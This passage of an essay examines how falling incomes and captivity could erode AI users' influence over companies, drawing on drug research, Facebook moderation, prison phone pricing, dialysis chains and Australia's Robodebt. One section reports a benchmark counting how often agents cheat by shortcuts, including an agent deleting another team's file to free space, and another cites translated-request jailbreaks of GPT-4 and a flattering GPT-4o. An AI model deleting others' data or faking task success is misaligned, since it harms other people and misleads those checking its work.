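To preserve relative purchasing power as well, transfers must grow as fast as output. Suppose ordinary people receive $70 of every $100 an economy produces, and output then quadruples to $400. A basic income of $70 would let them buy as much as before but reduce their share from 70% to 17.5%. To preserve their share, it would have to pay $280.

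Income from capital could also replace wages, but the average can hide how unevenly that income is distributed. Suppose ten users receive $400,000 in dividends between them. Their average income is still $40,000, but one might get $310,000 and the other nine $10,000 each. If people with $10,000 cancel at the same rate as before, only about three of the ten will still subscribe. A company that listened to its subscribers would then give much more weight to the richest user. Restrepo suggests that governments could distribute income from computing more evenly, through a universal income or by treating computing as a public resource.

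Users can also lose influence without losing income. If users spend the same but businesses, governments and AI-driven companies spend so much more that users supply only 10% of revenue, users still have the same absolute purchasing power. Each cancellation still costs the company $60 a year, so users lose leverage mainly when other buyers want something different. Consumers' share of revenue is already falling at OpenAI.

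A shortage of chips would make this case worse for users, because the $180 of computing that serves a subscriber could be sold to a business instead. If businesses bid its price up to $230, the company would make only $10 more by keeping the subscriber than by selling to a business. At $260, it would make $20 more if the subscriber left. It could raise the subscription price, but users whose incomes hadn't grown might not be able to pay. Scarce computing would then be like the land in Barnett's argument, because people with as much money as before may be outbid by richer buyers.

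The remaining possibility is that wages fall but AI becomes so cheap that almost everyone can still buy it. Suppose incomes fall to $10,000 and a subscription costs $1 a month, of which 75 cents covers computing. Other buyers use more AI as prices fall, so their spending stays the same. Users can afford as much AI as before but less of most other things. This resembles the future Kulveit and colleagues describe in which entertainment is plentiful but people struggle to pay for necessities.

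Having access to AI wouldn't give these users much leverage. The company makes only $3 a year from each user, so a political group that offered it $5 per user for slanted answers would be offering more than the company could lose in a year if everyone left. The company would also hesitate to spend $10 million on a repair that nobody else needed, because it makes only $3 million a year from all of these users. They would have better protection against cuts in quality meant to save computing, because the company would also save less from those cuts.

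These cases can also occur together. For example, a basic income might protect people's living standards while businesses increased their spending much faster. Current US data most resemble the case in which other buyers' spending grows faster, because average hourly pay is rising while workers' share of income falls.

### Would companies let their customers run out of money?

A common objection to these scenarios is that companies need customers. If nobody can afford their products, their profits will disappear, so business owners should want to prevent a collapse in ordinary people's incomes. People often cite Henry Ford as an example, because he paid his workers more than other employers did, supposedly so that they could buy his cars.

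No company gains much by protecting consumer demand on its own. Suppose 1,000 equally large companies employ everyone, and workers spread their spending evenly among them. One company replaces workers who earned $1 million a year with AI that costs $200,000. It saves $800,000, while those workers' lost spending costs it only $1,000 in sales. The other 999 companies bear the rest of the loss, and each has the same reason to replace its workers. If all 1,000 do so, each saves $800,000 but loses $1 million in sales.

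A government could solve this problem by taxing every company and paying everyone a basic income, but business owners as a group might not want that. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which owners control policy and AI replaces all skilled workers. Each good has a single owner who can mass-produce it. People buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. "Luxuries" here include anything that depends on middle-class buyers.

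In a simple example, everyone earns $120, and each good sells for $10 and costs $5 to make. People buy the first 12 goods, and the owner of each good makes $5 per person, so the owners together make $60 per person. The government then taxes profits at 40% and uses the money to pay everyone a basic income of $30. People now have $150 and buy 15 goods, but each owner keeps only $3 per person, so the owners together keep $45 per person.

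The owners of goods 13, 14 and 15 gain $3 each, because nobody could afford their products before. The owners of the first 12 goods lose $2 each, so owners as a group lose $15. When they give consumers money, they get only part of it back as profit, since they have to spend some of it on making the extra goods.

So the owners with the largest market, those whose companies sell necessities, don't favor a basic income. They already reach everyone and would be paying for their customers to buy other companies' products. A luxury producer wants a basic income just large enough for people to afford its product. If the government can't collect enough tax for that, the producer may prefer to restrict AI so that skilled workers keep their jobs and salaries.

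Which owners win depends on how they influence policy. Saint-Paul finds that a luxury producer with the deciding say will usually choose AI with a basic income. If owners instead compete by offering money to policymakers, the necessity producers outbid the luxury producers and there is no basic income. In the example, the necessity producers would pay up to $24 per person to stop the tax, while the luxury producers would pay at most $9 to keep it.

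Saint-Paul also finds exceptions. If necessity producers expect that popular pressure will lead to high taxes once AI replaces skilled workers, they may try to block AI itself. Owners who value keeping their businesses running, beyond the profit they earn, will also fight harder to preserve a middle class. The model gives workers no political power of their own, so it doesn't show whether voters would insist on a basic income that owners opposed.

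The model also leaves out most other sources of demand, and these could make ordinary consumers even less necessary. Governments can buy AI for their armies and tax offices. Wealthy people can buy medical research, large estates or private space travel. Companies can buy chips and power plants to build more AI. Spending by these buyers could support a large and profitable economy in which most people bought very little.

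Investment is the least secure of these, because companies usually build data centers in the hope of selling something later. An AI company that sells to a supermarket chain depends indirectly on the chain's shoppers. If those shoppers ran out of money, the chain might cut its AI budget, and investors might stop paying for new data centers. A sudden fall in ordinary incomes could hurt AI companies badly in the short run. They would then have a reason to want consumers to have money, but they couldn't profitably provide it on their own. A slower decline would give them time to find other buyers.

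AI companies might also disagree about a basic income. Their subscriptions now look like luxuries in Saint-Paul's sense, since richer households are much more likely to pay for them. A company that relies on individual subscribers could gain from a basic income large enough to keep them subscribing, if its own taxes weren't too high, while a company that sells mainly to governments would gain much less. But even the first company would have no commercial reason to support payments that grew as fast as the economy, which users would need to keep their relative purchasing power.

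## What happens to quality when customers have little to spend?

How companies treat poor customers today gives some idea of what AI users could expect if their incomes fell. Companies develop relatively few new products for them, but even small payments can get people better service when good service is cheap to provide.

### New products follow the money

Drug companies do more research on a disease when they expect to sell more medicine for it. This is hard to prove, because a good new drug can also create a large market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, got around this by using the aging of the US population. They worked out how much people of each age used each category of drug, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how each category's potential market changed as the baby boomers grew older. They then compared those changes with the number of new drugs that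 the US Food and Drug Administration approved in each category.

Fewer new drugs entered the shrinking markets for drugs taken mostly by young people, while more entered the growing markets for those taken by the middle-aged. When a category's potential market grew by 1%, the number of new drugs rose by about 6%, or about 4% excluding generics (copies of existing drugs). In other data, a 1% rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4% in the actual market, so even effects this large are consistent with innovation growing in proportion to what people actually spend.

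The theoretical model in the same paper shows how research can stop altogether in a small market. Let π be the yearly profit of the company with the best drug for a disease, n the average number of new drugs per year, and r the interest rate. The company earns π until a better drug replaces its own, so having the best drug is worth π / (r + n). Companies do more research until this equals C, the average cost of developing a new drug. Rearranging gives

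n = π / C − r,

or zero if the right-hand side is negative.

Suppose a new drug costs $1 billion to develop, the interest rate is 5%, and the best drug earns a profit of $250 million a year. Then n is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2, or one new drug every five years. If the patients' incomes halve, the profit falls to $125 million, and a new drug arrives about every 13 years. If the profit falls to $50 million, companies stop doing research on the disease, even though the patients are still buying medicine.

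Population aging mainly changes how many customers there are, not how much each can pay, so it's only indirect evidence about poverty. Diseases that mostly affect poor people are a more direct test. *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development* reports that 850 new medical products came to market between 2000 and 2011, of which 37 were for neglected diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis. These diseases accounted for 10.5% of the world's disease burden, measured in years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. A proportional share would have been about 89 products. Of the 37, only four were drugs with a new active ingredient, 25 were new uses or new forms of existing drugs, and eight were vaccines.

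The difference in research spending was much larger. *Innovation in neglected tropical disease drug discovery and development* reports that in 1999 the world spent about $307 on noninfectious respiratory diseases for each year of healthy life lost to them, but only $3 on neglected tropical diseases. Poverty may not explain the whole gap, since some of the neglected diseases may be harder to treat, but scientific difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

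Funders later put much more money into drugs for neglected diseases. *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases* (Cohen, Dibner and Wilson, 2010) concluded that approving more drugs was necessary but not enough to get them to patients. An AI company could likewise build an excellent tutor or medical adviser that the people who most need it can't afford.

Ordinary shopping shows a milder version of the same pattern. Jaravel (2019), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, used scanner data from US stores to compare the prices richer and poorer households paid between 2004 and 2015. Prices rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth than for the richest fifth, which adds up to about 7% over the period. The annual gap was 0.88 points after counting the benefits of greater product variety, and 0.37 points across everything households bought, including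 things stores don't scan.

Jaravel argues that richer households' spending grew faster, so companies launched more products for them. The new products competed with existing ones and kept their prices down. To test whether spending caused this, Jaravel looked at changes in demand that came from population trends, much as Acemoglu and Linn had done. Jaravel calculates that this process accounts for more than half of the inflation gap.

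Because companies follow the growth in spending, poorer households can fall behind in this way when their relative purchasing power declines, even if their incomes don't. Acemoglu and Linn's results suggest that drug research responds to market changes 10 to 20 years before they happen. AI companies work on much shorter schedules, but if they also plan for the customers they expect to have, users could lose some influence before they lose any income.

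Unlike patients with neglected diseases, poor AI users can benefit from fixes made for richer customers. A drug for high blood pressure doesn't help someone with sleeping sickness, but an unemployed person and a lawyer can use the same AI model. Poor users are therefore most at risk of neglect where their needs differ from those of richer users, for example when they need advice on local welfare rules or answers in a language that few rich people speak.

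### How Facebook divided its moderation

Facebook is a useful comparison because rich and poor users get the same free app, but the company earns much more from advertising to the rich ones. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that, according to a 2020 summary, 84% of Facebook's efforts against misinformation went to the United States and 16% to the rest of the world. Ranking Digital Rights (2021) put the US share of the budget at 87%. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) cited a report in The Atlantic that 13% of staff hours spent moderating misinformation went to countries outside the US, where 90% of users lived.

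If 10% of users get 87% of the effort, each of them gets about 60 times as much as a user elsewhere. The gap in revenue per user was smaller, though still large. Facebook reported revenue of about $54 per user in the US and Canada for the last quarter of 2020, compared with $17 in Europe and $4 in Asia and the Pacific. Users in the US and Canada were about a tenth of the total and brought in about half of the revenue, roughly nine times as much per person as everyone else.

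So revenue can't be the whole explanation. The US held an election in 2020, and American politicians and journalists were watching Facebook closely. Facebook's managers also lived in the US and could read the posts themselves. This would have drawn attention to American misinformation even if American users had brought in no more revenue than other users.

Facebook disputed the criticism. It said it had spent $13 billion on safety and hired more than 40,000 people to work on it, according to The Daily Beast's *These Are the Most Damning Bits From ‘The Facebook Papers’*. These totals don't show where Facebook spent the money. A spokesman also told The New York Times that the misinformation figures left out the company's fact-checking partners, most of whom were outside the US. Counting them would narrow the gap, though we don't know by how much.

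The documents also suggest that revenue alone didn't determine which countries Facebook protected. Facebook sorted countries into tiers for protection, and the top tier included Brazil and India as well as the US. The company earned little from each Indian user, but India had more users than any other country, and violence there could cause a scandal anywhere. High priority still didn't guarantee good results. Platformer's *The tier list* describes an internal test in 2019, in which new accounts in India that followed Facebook's recommendations were soon shown large amounts of hate speech and misinformation.

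In some places users couldn't easily complain. According to a January 2021 note described in CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*, Facebook had translated only a few of its categories for reporting hate speech into Pashto, one of Afghanistan's main languages. The Taliban took over the country months later. Translating a menu costs very little, but when people can't report a problem, the company gets less evidence that it exists, and managers have less reason to hire moderators who speak the language.

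Valuable users can lose protection too. In January 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would end its professional fact-checking program in the US while initially keeping it in other countries. Republicans had long accused the company of censorship and were about to take over the White House. US users brought in the most revenue per person but were the first to lose the program, so politics can sometimes outweigh spending.

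### Small payments can still buy effort

Some of the best evidence that poor customers' money matters comes from rural India. For *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery*, Das, Holla and colleagues (2016) sent actors to doctors and other providers to describe the symptoms of particular illnesses. Because the researchers knew which illness each actor was portraying, they could check whether the provider asked the right questions and recommended the right treatment.

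Some of the doctors worked for a salary in a public clinic and also saw paying patients in a private one. They did better on every measure of quality in their private clinics. They had the same training in both places, so the difference probably came from how hard they tried. Payment is the obvious reason, although public and private clinics can differ in other ways, such as how they are run.

Small payments can be enough to motivate extra care because the care also costs little. Suppose five more minutes with a patient cost a private doctor 50 cents' worth of time and make the patient 20 percentage points more likely to come back for five later visits. If the doctor makes $1 on each visit, the extra care brings in $1 on average, so it's worth providing. A doctor on a fixed salary would earn nothing extra from it. But if patients became so poor that the private doctor could make only 40 cents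 per visit, the extra care would bring in less than it costs, and the private doctor would hurry too.

Providers who charged more were more likely to give the correct treatment, but they also gave more unnecessary treatments. Patients can't easily tell which medicines they need, much as AI users can't always tell good advice from flattery. Most private providers had no medical qualifications, yet they asked more of the recommended questions than public providers did and recommended correct treatments just as often.

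The closest AI equivalent to five more minutes with a doctor is more computing time on a difficult question. If the extra time costs a few cents and users value the better answer, even a small fee could pay for it. Small fees would do much less to fund a new model for a small group of users, because the group would have to cover a large cost before anyone benefits.

Poor customers also need some way to recognize good quality. In the 2012 working paper *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?*, Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott studied village markets for malaria drugs in Uganda. They sent undercover shoppers to buy drugs, tested the contents, and found that 37% of shops were selling fakes. A nonprofit program then began selling genuine drugs below the usual price in randomly chosen villages, and the number of existing shops there that sold fakes fell by about half.

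A person who takes a fake drug and stays sick may blame the illness. But when neighbors take a genuine drug and quickly recover, people can compare the two, and a shop that sells fakes can lose customers. This works less well where people misunderstand malaria. If someone takes an antimalarial for a fever that has another cause, recovery is weak evidence that the drug was genuine. The researchers found that some shops took advantage of such misconceptions.

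The new seller let villagers get better drugs with the money they already had. But it wasn't trying to maximize profit, so the experiment doesn't show that an honest company would enter a poor market on its own. A nonprofit or government could similarly offer a trustworthy AI assistant that people could compare with commercial ones. This should improve commercial assistants more at tasks like fixing a phone, where users see the result, than at tasks like investing, where luck can hide bad advice.

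### Neglect and exploitation

A company neglects its customers when it doesn't spend money on something they need because they would bring in too little, as when drug companies don't look for a cure for sleeping sickness. It exploits them when it makes money by misleading or harming them, as did the Ugandan shops that knowingly sold fake drugs. Neglect can do as much harm as exploitation. *Poor-quality antimalarials further health inequities in Uganda* (Evans, Higgins and colleagues, 2019) simulated malaria treatment for children under five and concluded that bad drugs widen existing health inequalities.

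Falling incomes make neglect more likely, since any improvement brings in less money. Their effect on exploitation is less clear, because poor people have less money to take but some may be more desperate. Suppose an AI company could sell a million users a $10 job-hunting service that it knows doesn't work. If 10% of them buy it, the company takes in $1 million. If many users then lose their jobs, half may be unable to afford the service, while 30% of the others buy it because they badly need work. The company would then take in $1.5 million, and it would have less to lose if these poorer customers left.

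Giving people money helps more with neglect than with exploitation. A basic income could make it profitable to offer the unemployed an assistant that understands welfare rules, but it would also give a dishonest company more to take from them. In Uganda, a better alternative made selling fakes less profitable. Laws against deceptive sales could also make it less profitable to deceive AI users, whether or not they had money.

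### Do poorer AI users get worse models?

Neglect in AI may show up as differences in quality between languages. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions machine-translated into 26 languages. GPT-4 answered 85.5% correctly in English but 62.0% in Telugu, which has more than 80 million speakers, mostly in India. GPT-4's safeguards were also weaker in some languages. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), by Yong, Menghini and Bach, translated 520 harmful requests and found that GPT-4 gave harmful responses to 53% of them in Zulu, compared with about 1% in English.

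These gaps don't follow income closely. GPT-4 did slightly better in Swahili (78.5%) than in Icelandic (76.5%), although Icelandic speakers are much richer. Its safeguards also failed for 43% of the requests in Scots Gaelic, which is spoken in a rich country. A model learns a language mainly from written text, and some languages have little of it online. Errors in the machine translations could also have lowered some scores. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results may be a poor guide to the size of the gaps in current models.

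Still, a company decides how hard to work on closing a gap. It can pay people to write training examples and test the model's safeguards in Zulu. That work costs about the same whether the speakers are rich or poor, so the company is less likely to earn the money back when they are poor.

Serving some languages also costs more. AI companies measure computing in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), by Petrov and colleagues, found that the same text can need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. If an answer costs 1 cent in English and 5 cents in another language, a user of that language who pays the same subscription brings the company less profit. The company would also save more by giving that user shorter answers or a smaller model.

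Companies can reduce this cost, and have. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it showed that a sample of Gujarati, another Indian language, needed less than a quarter as many tokens as before. Indian users have less money on average than American ones, but there are many of them. Smaller groups of poor users don't have the advantage of numbers.

Another possible test is to compare models by price, because people with little money are more likely to use cheap ones. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests that gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat by taking a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system and did so by deleting a large file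 that another team was using. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of faster, cheaper models, cheated in 62.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

Google's cheaper model may cheat more often because it is less capable, rather than because Google works less hard to make models honest for customers who pay less. The cheaper model is probably smaller, since companies usually make models cheaper by making them smaller. If a less capable model can't finish a task properly, a shortcut may be the only way it can appear to succeed.

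The models also come from different generations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) says the company built the model on Gemini 3.7 Flash and published it in September, two months before Neon. Google may have found better ways to prevent cheating in the meantime. Anthropic's results show that a newer version in the same product line can improve a lot, since Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Neon also cheated less than other Gemini 4 models, whose rates reached 19.5%. Even that rate is far below 3.8 Flash's, but we can't tell how much of the gap comes from size, age or lack of care.

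A fairer test would compare a cheap and an expensive model that one company released at about the same time, on tasks that both can complete honestly. In the tracker's newest results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which are at least from the same generation, cheated in 0.8% and 1.1% of runs. With so few scenarios, that difference is too small to mean much. Differences between companies can be far larger, with xAI's Grok 4.7 cheating in 50.9% of runs.

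A low price also doesn't mean that a model's customers are poor. Businesses use cheap models heavily, and if they switch when an agent deletes the wrong file, developers have a reason to fix such errors. Fixing them would also help poor users of the same models.

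## What happens to quality when customers cannot leave?

Private doctors in rural India had a reason to treat poor patients carefully, because those patients could see someone else next time. Prisoners' families, dialysis patients and Australians on welfare had far more money at stake but couldn't easily go elsewhere.

### Prison phone calls

A US prison or jail usually gives one company the right to provide its phone service. Prisoners and their families pay for the calls but can't choose or change the company. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone services, pointed out that these customers have no remedy if the company raises its prices or offers worse service (*Incarcerated People's Communications Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act*, 2024).

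Phone companies do compete, but for the jail's contract. They often win it by paying the jail a commission, which they recover by charging families more. Suppose a minute costs 5 cents to provide and families use a million minutes a year. One company offers to charge 7 cents and pay the jail nothing, while a rival offers to charge 20 cents and pay the jail 12. If the jail chooses the rival, the jail gets $120,000 a year and the rival makes $30,000, compared with the $20,000 the first company would have made. Another company could beat that offer by charging even more and passing most of the increase on to the jail. This can continue until a higher price would reduce calls so much that total revenue would fall.

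A 15-minute call from a small jail could cost as much as $12.10, according to the Benton Institute's *Furious at the FCC, Arkansas jail cancels inmate phone calls* (2025). In 2024 the Justice Department said that calls were often low quality, and that as many as a third of families with a relative in prison had gone into debt to pay for calls and visits.

Regulation has lowered prices, but slowly. Martha Wright-Reed, a blind grandmother who often spent hundreds of dollars a month on calls to her imprisoned grandson, asked the FCC to act in 2003. The FCC set its first caps ten years later, at 21 cents a minute for prepaid calls and 25 cents for collect calls, but only for calls between states. In 2015 it tried to cap rates for calls within states too, but a federal court ruled in 2017 that it lacked the authority. Congress gave it that authority in January 2023, in a law named after Wright-Reed.

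In July 2024 the FCC banned commissions and cut the price cap for prison phone calls from 14 cents a minute to 6. Many facilities still hadn't changed their contracts when the agency postponed the new rules in mid-2025, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *FCC postpones its groundbreaking 2024 rules* (2025). That October the FCC voted for caps up to 83% higher than the 2024 ones (Bertram, *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps*, 2025). In its replacement order, *Incarcerated People's Communications Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025), the FCC argued that the old caps could leave companies unable to recover their costs, partly because it had counted free minutes that brought in no revenue.

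Companies had to comply with the higher caps by April 2026. Prisons can now charge up to 11 cents a minute. The caps for jails range from 10 to 19 cents and are highest for the smallest jails, where a 15-minute call can cost up to $2.85. In October 2026 a federal appeals court upheld most of the 2024 order, including the ban on commissions, but did not restore the lower caps. UCC Media Justice, an advocacy group involved in the litigation, expects the same court to hear arguments about the higher caps in 2027. One of the largest phone companies has asked to charge more than the caps allow, according to Law360's *Ga. Sheriff Says Call Rate Cap Waiver Needed For Rural Jails*.

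The sheriff of Baxter County, Arkansas, responded to the 2024 caps by ending the jail's calls to family and friends on March 30, 2025. In KTLO's *Sheriff Montgomery says change to inmate phone system was business decision* (2025), the sheriff described this as a business decision about local tax money. Quandt (2026), in *When Phone Calls Are Shut Off for Prisoners*, describes a father who spent three months there awaiting trial. His two younger children had no contact with him because the jail also bars visits from children under seven. In *FCC releases final version order gutting 2024 phone cap regulations*, Prison Phone Justice said it knew of no other jail that had ended calls in response to the caps. A price cap can stop a company from overcharging captive customers, but it doesn't require anyone to serve them.

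Families have also won changes through politics. Hirschman's "lazy monopoly" could get rid of its most demanding customers because they had somewhere else to go, but a prison phone company's angry customers cannot leave. Bolts' *Priced Out of Phone Calls Home* reports that campaigns by families and other activists have led five states to make prison calls free. It also describes a prisoner who, even at 6 cents a minute, would have had to give up food or hygiene items to afford more calls.

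### Dialysis clinics

Dialysis patients can find it hard to switch clinics, even though Medicare, the US public health insurance program, covers most of them and lets them use any clinic that has room. Their kidneys have failed, so they need a machine to clean their blood, typically three times a week for three to four hours at a time. About a third of local markets have only one clinic, and traveling farther for each treatment is hard for people who are ill and mostly poor.

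*How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 1,200 independent clinics that large chains bought between 1998 and 2010. Patients had chosen their clinic but had no say in who bought it. The table shows how treatment changed.

| Measure | Change after a chain bought the clinic |
|---|---|
| Dose of Epogen, a drug for anemia | +129% |
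| Nurses per technician | −15.1% |
| Patients per employee | +11.7% |
| Chance that a patient goes into the hospital in a given month | +4.2% |
| Chance that a new patient survives the first year | −1.7% |
| Chance that a new patient gets a transplant or joins the waiting list in the first year | −8.5% |
| Medicare's payment per session | +6.9% |

These are proportional changes. Out of every 1,000 new patients, about 13 fewer were alive after a year and about 11 fewer had received a transplant or joined the waiting list. But patients became slightly more likely to have their blood adequately cleaned.

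Medicare paid for Epogen by the unit, and the chains could buy it more cheaply than independent clinics could, so they had a strong reason to use more. High doses can cause heart problems. A clinic also loses income when a dialysis patient gets a transplant, though the study couldn't establish whether clinics referred fewer patients or transplant centers rejected more.

Patients could have punished the chains by leaving, but they were no more likely to switch clinics after a takeover than before. In a typical month, 98.4% of patients were at the same clinic as the month before. The clinics' profit, before fixed costs such as rent, rose by $16.81 per session, or about $2,600 a year for a patient who came three times a week. If a clinic had been making $8,000 a year from each patient, about a quarter of its patients would have had to leave to cancel out that gain. Some of the extra profit came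 from cheaper drugs, so not all of it came from worse care.

Nearby rivals didn't help much. Treatment changed in about the same way whether or not a purchase reduced local competition, even where the clinic had been the only one in its area. Regulators could also easily miss these purchases, because most US mergers are too small to require reporting, as Wollmann (2020) explains in *How to Get Away with Merger*.

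Chains didn't buy clinics at random, so the clinics they chose might have changed anyway. To reduce this bias, Eliason and colleagues compared each clinic with itself before and after the purchase, used clinics that hadn't changed hands to account for wider trends, and adjusted for patients' health. New patients looked slightly healthier after takeovers, which would tend to hide harm. But the researchers couldn't observe some factors, such as how reliably patients kept appointments, and their survival figures left out patients who changed clinics. They also had no comparison group of dialysis patients who could switch easily, so they couldn't measure how much better the chains would have treated such patients.

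The overuse of Epogen ended when Medicare began, in 2011, to pay clinics a single amount per session for dialysis and anemia drugs together, so that each extra dose cost the clinic money. The average dose fell to about half its peak, according to Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Bundled Payments on Provider Behavior and Patient Outcomes*. They estimated that a 9.6% cut in the dose reduced deaths by 4.2% but increased blood transfusions by 13%. Clinics had to pay for the drug but not for transfusions, so they had a reason to give some patients too little Epogen.

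This correction came four years after the US Food and Drug Administration had warned doctors about the drug, and it did not directly address staffing or transplants. Medicare also began cutting payments to clinics that scored badly on quality. Bertuzzi, Eliason and colleagues (2023), in *Gaming and Effort in Performance Pay*, found that patients who would have lowered a clinic's score were 14% to 72% more likely to switch clinics, often in ways that suggested the move was involuntary. Clinics may therefore have pushed some patients out, even though patients seldom left a bad clinic by choice.

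### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The people it pursued weren't buying anything and couldn't choose a different welfare agency. Many no longer received benefits, so they couldn't escape by giving them up.

The scheme began in 2015, and the government largely automated it in 2016. It compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. When the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips or other evidence, it often divided the yearly income evenly across 26 two-week periods. But Australia calculates benefits from earnings in each two-week period, and many recipients work irregularly.

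A student might have no work from July to December and correctly receive benefits, then earn A$26,000 in a job from January to June. Averaging spreads this income across the year, so the student appears to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks, including in the months without work. The system then demands repayment of benefits the student was entitled to. To avoid paying, the student has to find old records and show the debt is wrong.

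When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he said the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

People could complain or appeal, but a successful appeal mostly helped only the person who made it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging couldn't establish a debt. The government kept using the method and didn't challenge the ruling in court, where a loss might have applied to everyone. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton sued with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, and the government dropped the debt before a judge could rule on the method.

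A second client, Deanna Amato, got further. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid, and the Federal Court declared it invalid. The government had stopped relying on averaging alone about a week earlier. In May 2020 it promised to refund hundreds of thousands of debts, and the class action later won A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission, an independent public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal." It also found that government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began.

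The Australian government took more than three years after automation to concede the error in court, while OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within three days. OpenAI had annoyed customers who could leave, and it had the previous model ready to restore. The government had no customers to lose and was collecting money from the error.

The comparison probably makes companies look better than they are. OpenAI had little reason to defend that version of GPT-4o, and anyone could see the fault by asking it a question. A company that profits from a fault may resist fixing it for much longer, as prison phone companies did. But if an ordinary phone company had made a similar averaging error in its customers' bills, many of them could have switched companies without waiting for a judge.

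### What money adds when nobody can leave

If nobody can leave, the discipline condition gives an expected loss of zero, however much profit each user brings in. Medicare paid about $128 per dialysis session, or roughly $20,000 a year for a patient treated three times a week. That is more than 80 times what a $20-a-month AI subscriber pays, but that revenue didn't protect patients when chains bought their clinics.

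Money helps when cost is what stops someone from leaving. A dialysis patient who can pay for a driver can try a better clinic across town. But a prisoner's family can't switch phone companies at any price, because the jail allows only one.

Families can make shorter calls when the price rises, which somewhat limits what the company can charge. Richer families don't need to cut back as much, so giving all families more money could let the company charge more. In the example of the competing bids, the jail would still have a reason to choose the company that paid it the largest commission.

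People with money can also hire a lawyer, but this often isn't worthwhile for one person. The average false debt under Robodebt was about A$4,000, and going to court could easily have cost more, so even someone with savings might have been better off paying the debt. Legal aid and the class action let people challenge the method without each paying for a separate case.

Captive customers' spending already gives them little influence, so they would lose less of it than other customers if their incomes fell. But other customers could become captive if lower incomes left them unable to afford to switch.

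### How AI users could become captive

AI users could gradually become captive as their assistants accumulate information about them. After years of conversations, an assistant may have a record of a user's medical history, family and writing style that a rival would lack. A personal agent that handles tasks such as paying bills and booking travel would be even harder to replace, because the user would have to reconnect every account, repeat old instructions and risk a missed payment during the switch.

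The amount by which a company can make its service worse before a user gains by leaving is roughly

its advantage over the best alternative + (cost of switching ÷ months the user expects to stay).

Say an assistant is worth $10 a month more to its user than the best alternative, after subtracting the price of each. Switching would take ten hours, which the user values at $20 an hour, and the user expects to keep the new assistant for 20 months. Switching therefore costs $10 a month, so the company can make the user up to $20 a month worse off through higher prices, slower answers or slanted advice before the user would gain by leaving. If a rival offers a tool that transfers everything in an hour, the limit falls to $11.

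AI could make switching tools much better. A new agent might read the old one's records, set up the accounts and cancel the old subscription. But the old company has a reason to make its records hard to export, and its agent may give biased advice to a user who asks whether to switch.

Employers and government agencies could also choose an assistant for people who have no say in the decision. A company might buy one for its staff because it is cheap or because it reports on their work, much as a jail chooses a phone company for the commission it pays the jail. The staff could use a different assistant at home, but they would have to change jobs to avoid the company's assistant at work.

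Having too few suppliers would be a problem even if switching were easy. If the cost of training AI left only a few companies and they all adopted the same practices, switching would be like leaving one chain's dialysis clinic for another chain's clinic that used the same doses.

### Can AI users still leave?

For now, most individual AI users can leave, and they are much less captive than prisoners or dialysis patients. More than half of new subscribers stop paying within a year, many developers can change models by editing one line of code, and free versions let people try a rival before they cancel.

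But most of this evidence is about people who left because of the price, because a better model came out, or for unrecorded reasons. A more useful test would be to check whether more people leave after quality falls, as the dialysis researchers did. The evidence also comes mainly from chatbots and programming tools, and people who have relied on a personal agent for five years may behave differently.

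Open-weight models give users another way to leave a provider. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer can't withdraw that copy or quietly make it worse. People who wanted to keep GPT-4o after OpenAI retired it couldn't do this, because OpenAI hadn't published its weights. Several companies can also offer the same open-weight model, so a customer who dislikes one company's price or privacy policy can switch to another and keep using the same model.

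A good open-weight model also limits what other companies can do to people who never use it. In the example above, suppose a new open-weight model reduces the assistant's advantage from $10 a month to $2. The company can then take at most $12 a month from the user instead of $20. This protection weakens if open-weight models fall further behind, or if their developers stop publishing new ones.

Even when a model's weights are free to download, running it takes computing power that someone has to pay for. Small models can run on an ordinary laptop, but the largest need expensive hardware, so most people would have to pay a company to run them. If other companies offer the same model, the price may be little more than the cost of computing, but someone with almost no money may be unable to pay even that. Downloading a model also doesn't recover the memories stored in the old assistant.

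An open-weight model also can't replace a system that someone else has chosen. If a welfare agency used AI to decide who owed it money, someone wrongly billed could use another model to find the error and write an appeal. But the agency's system would still determine whether that person got another demand for payment.

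## Can users keep their influence if someone else pays?

People who can't afford an AI assistant may still get one if an advertiser, an employer or a government pays for it. Their influence over the AI company then depends on whether it loses money when they leave.

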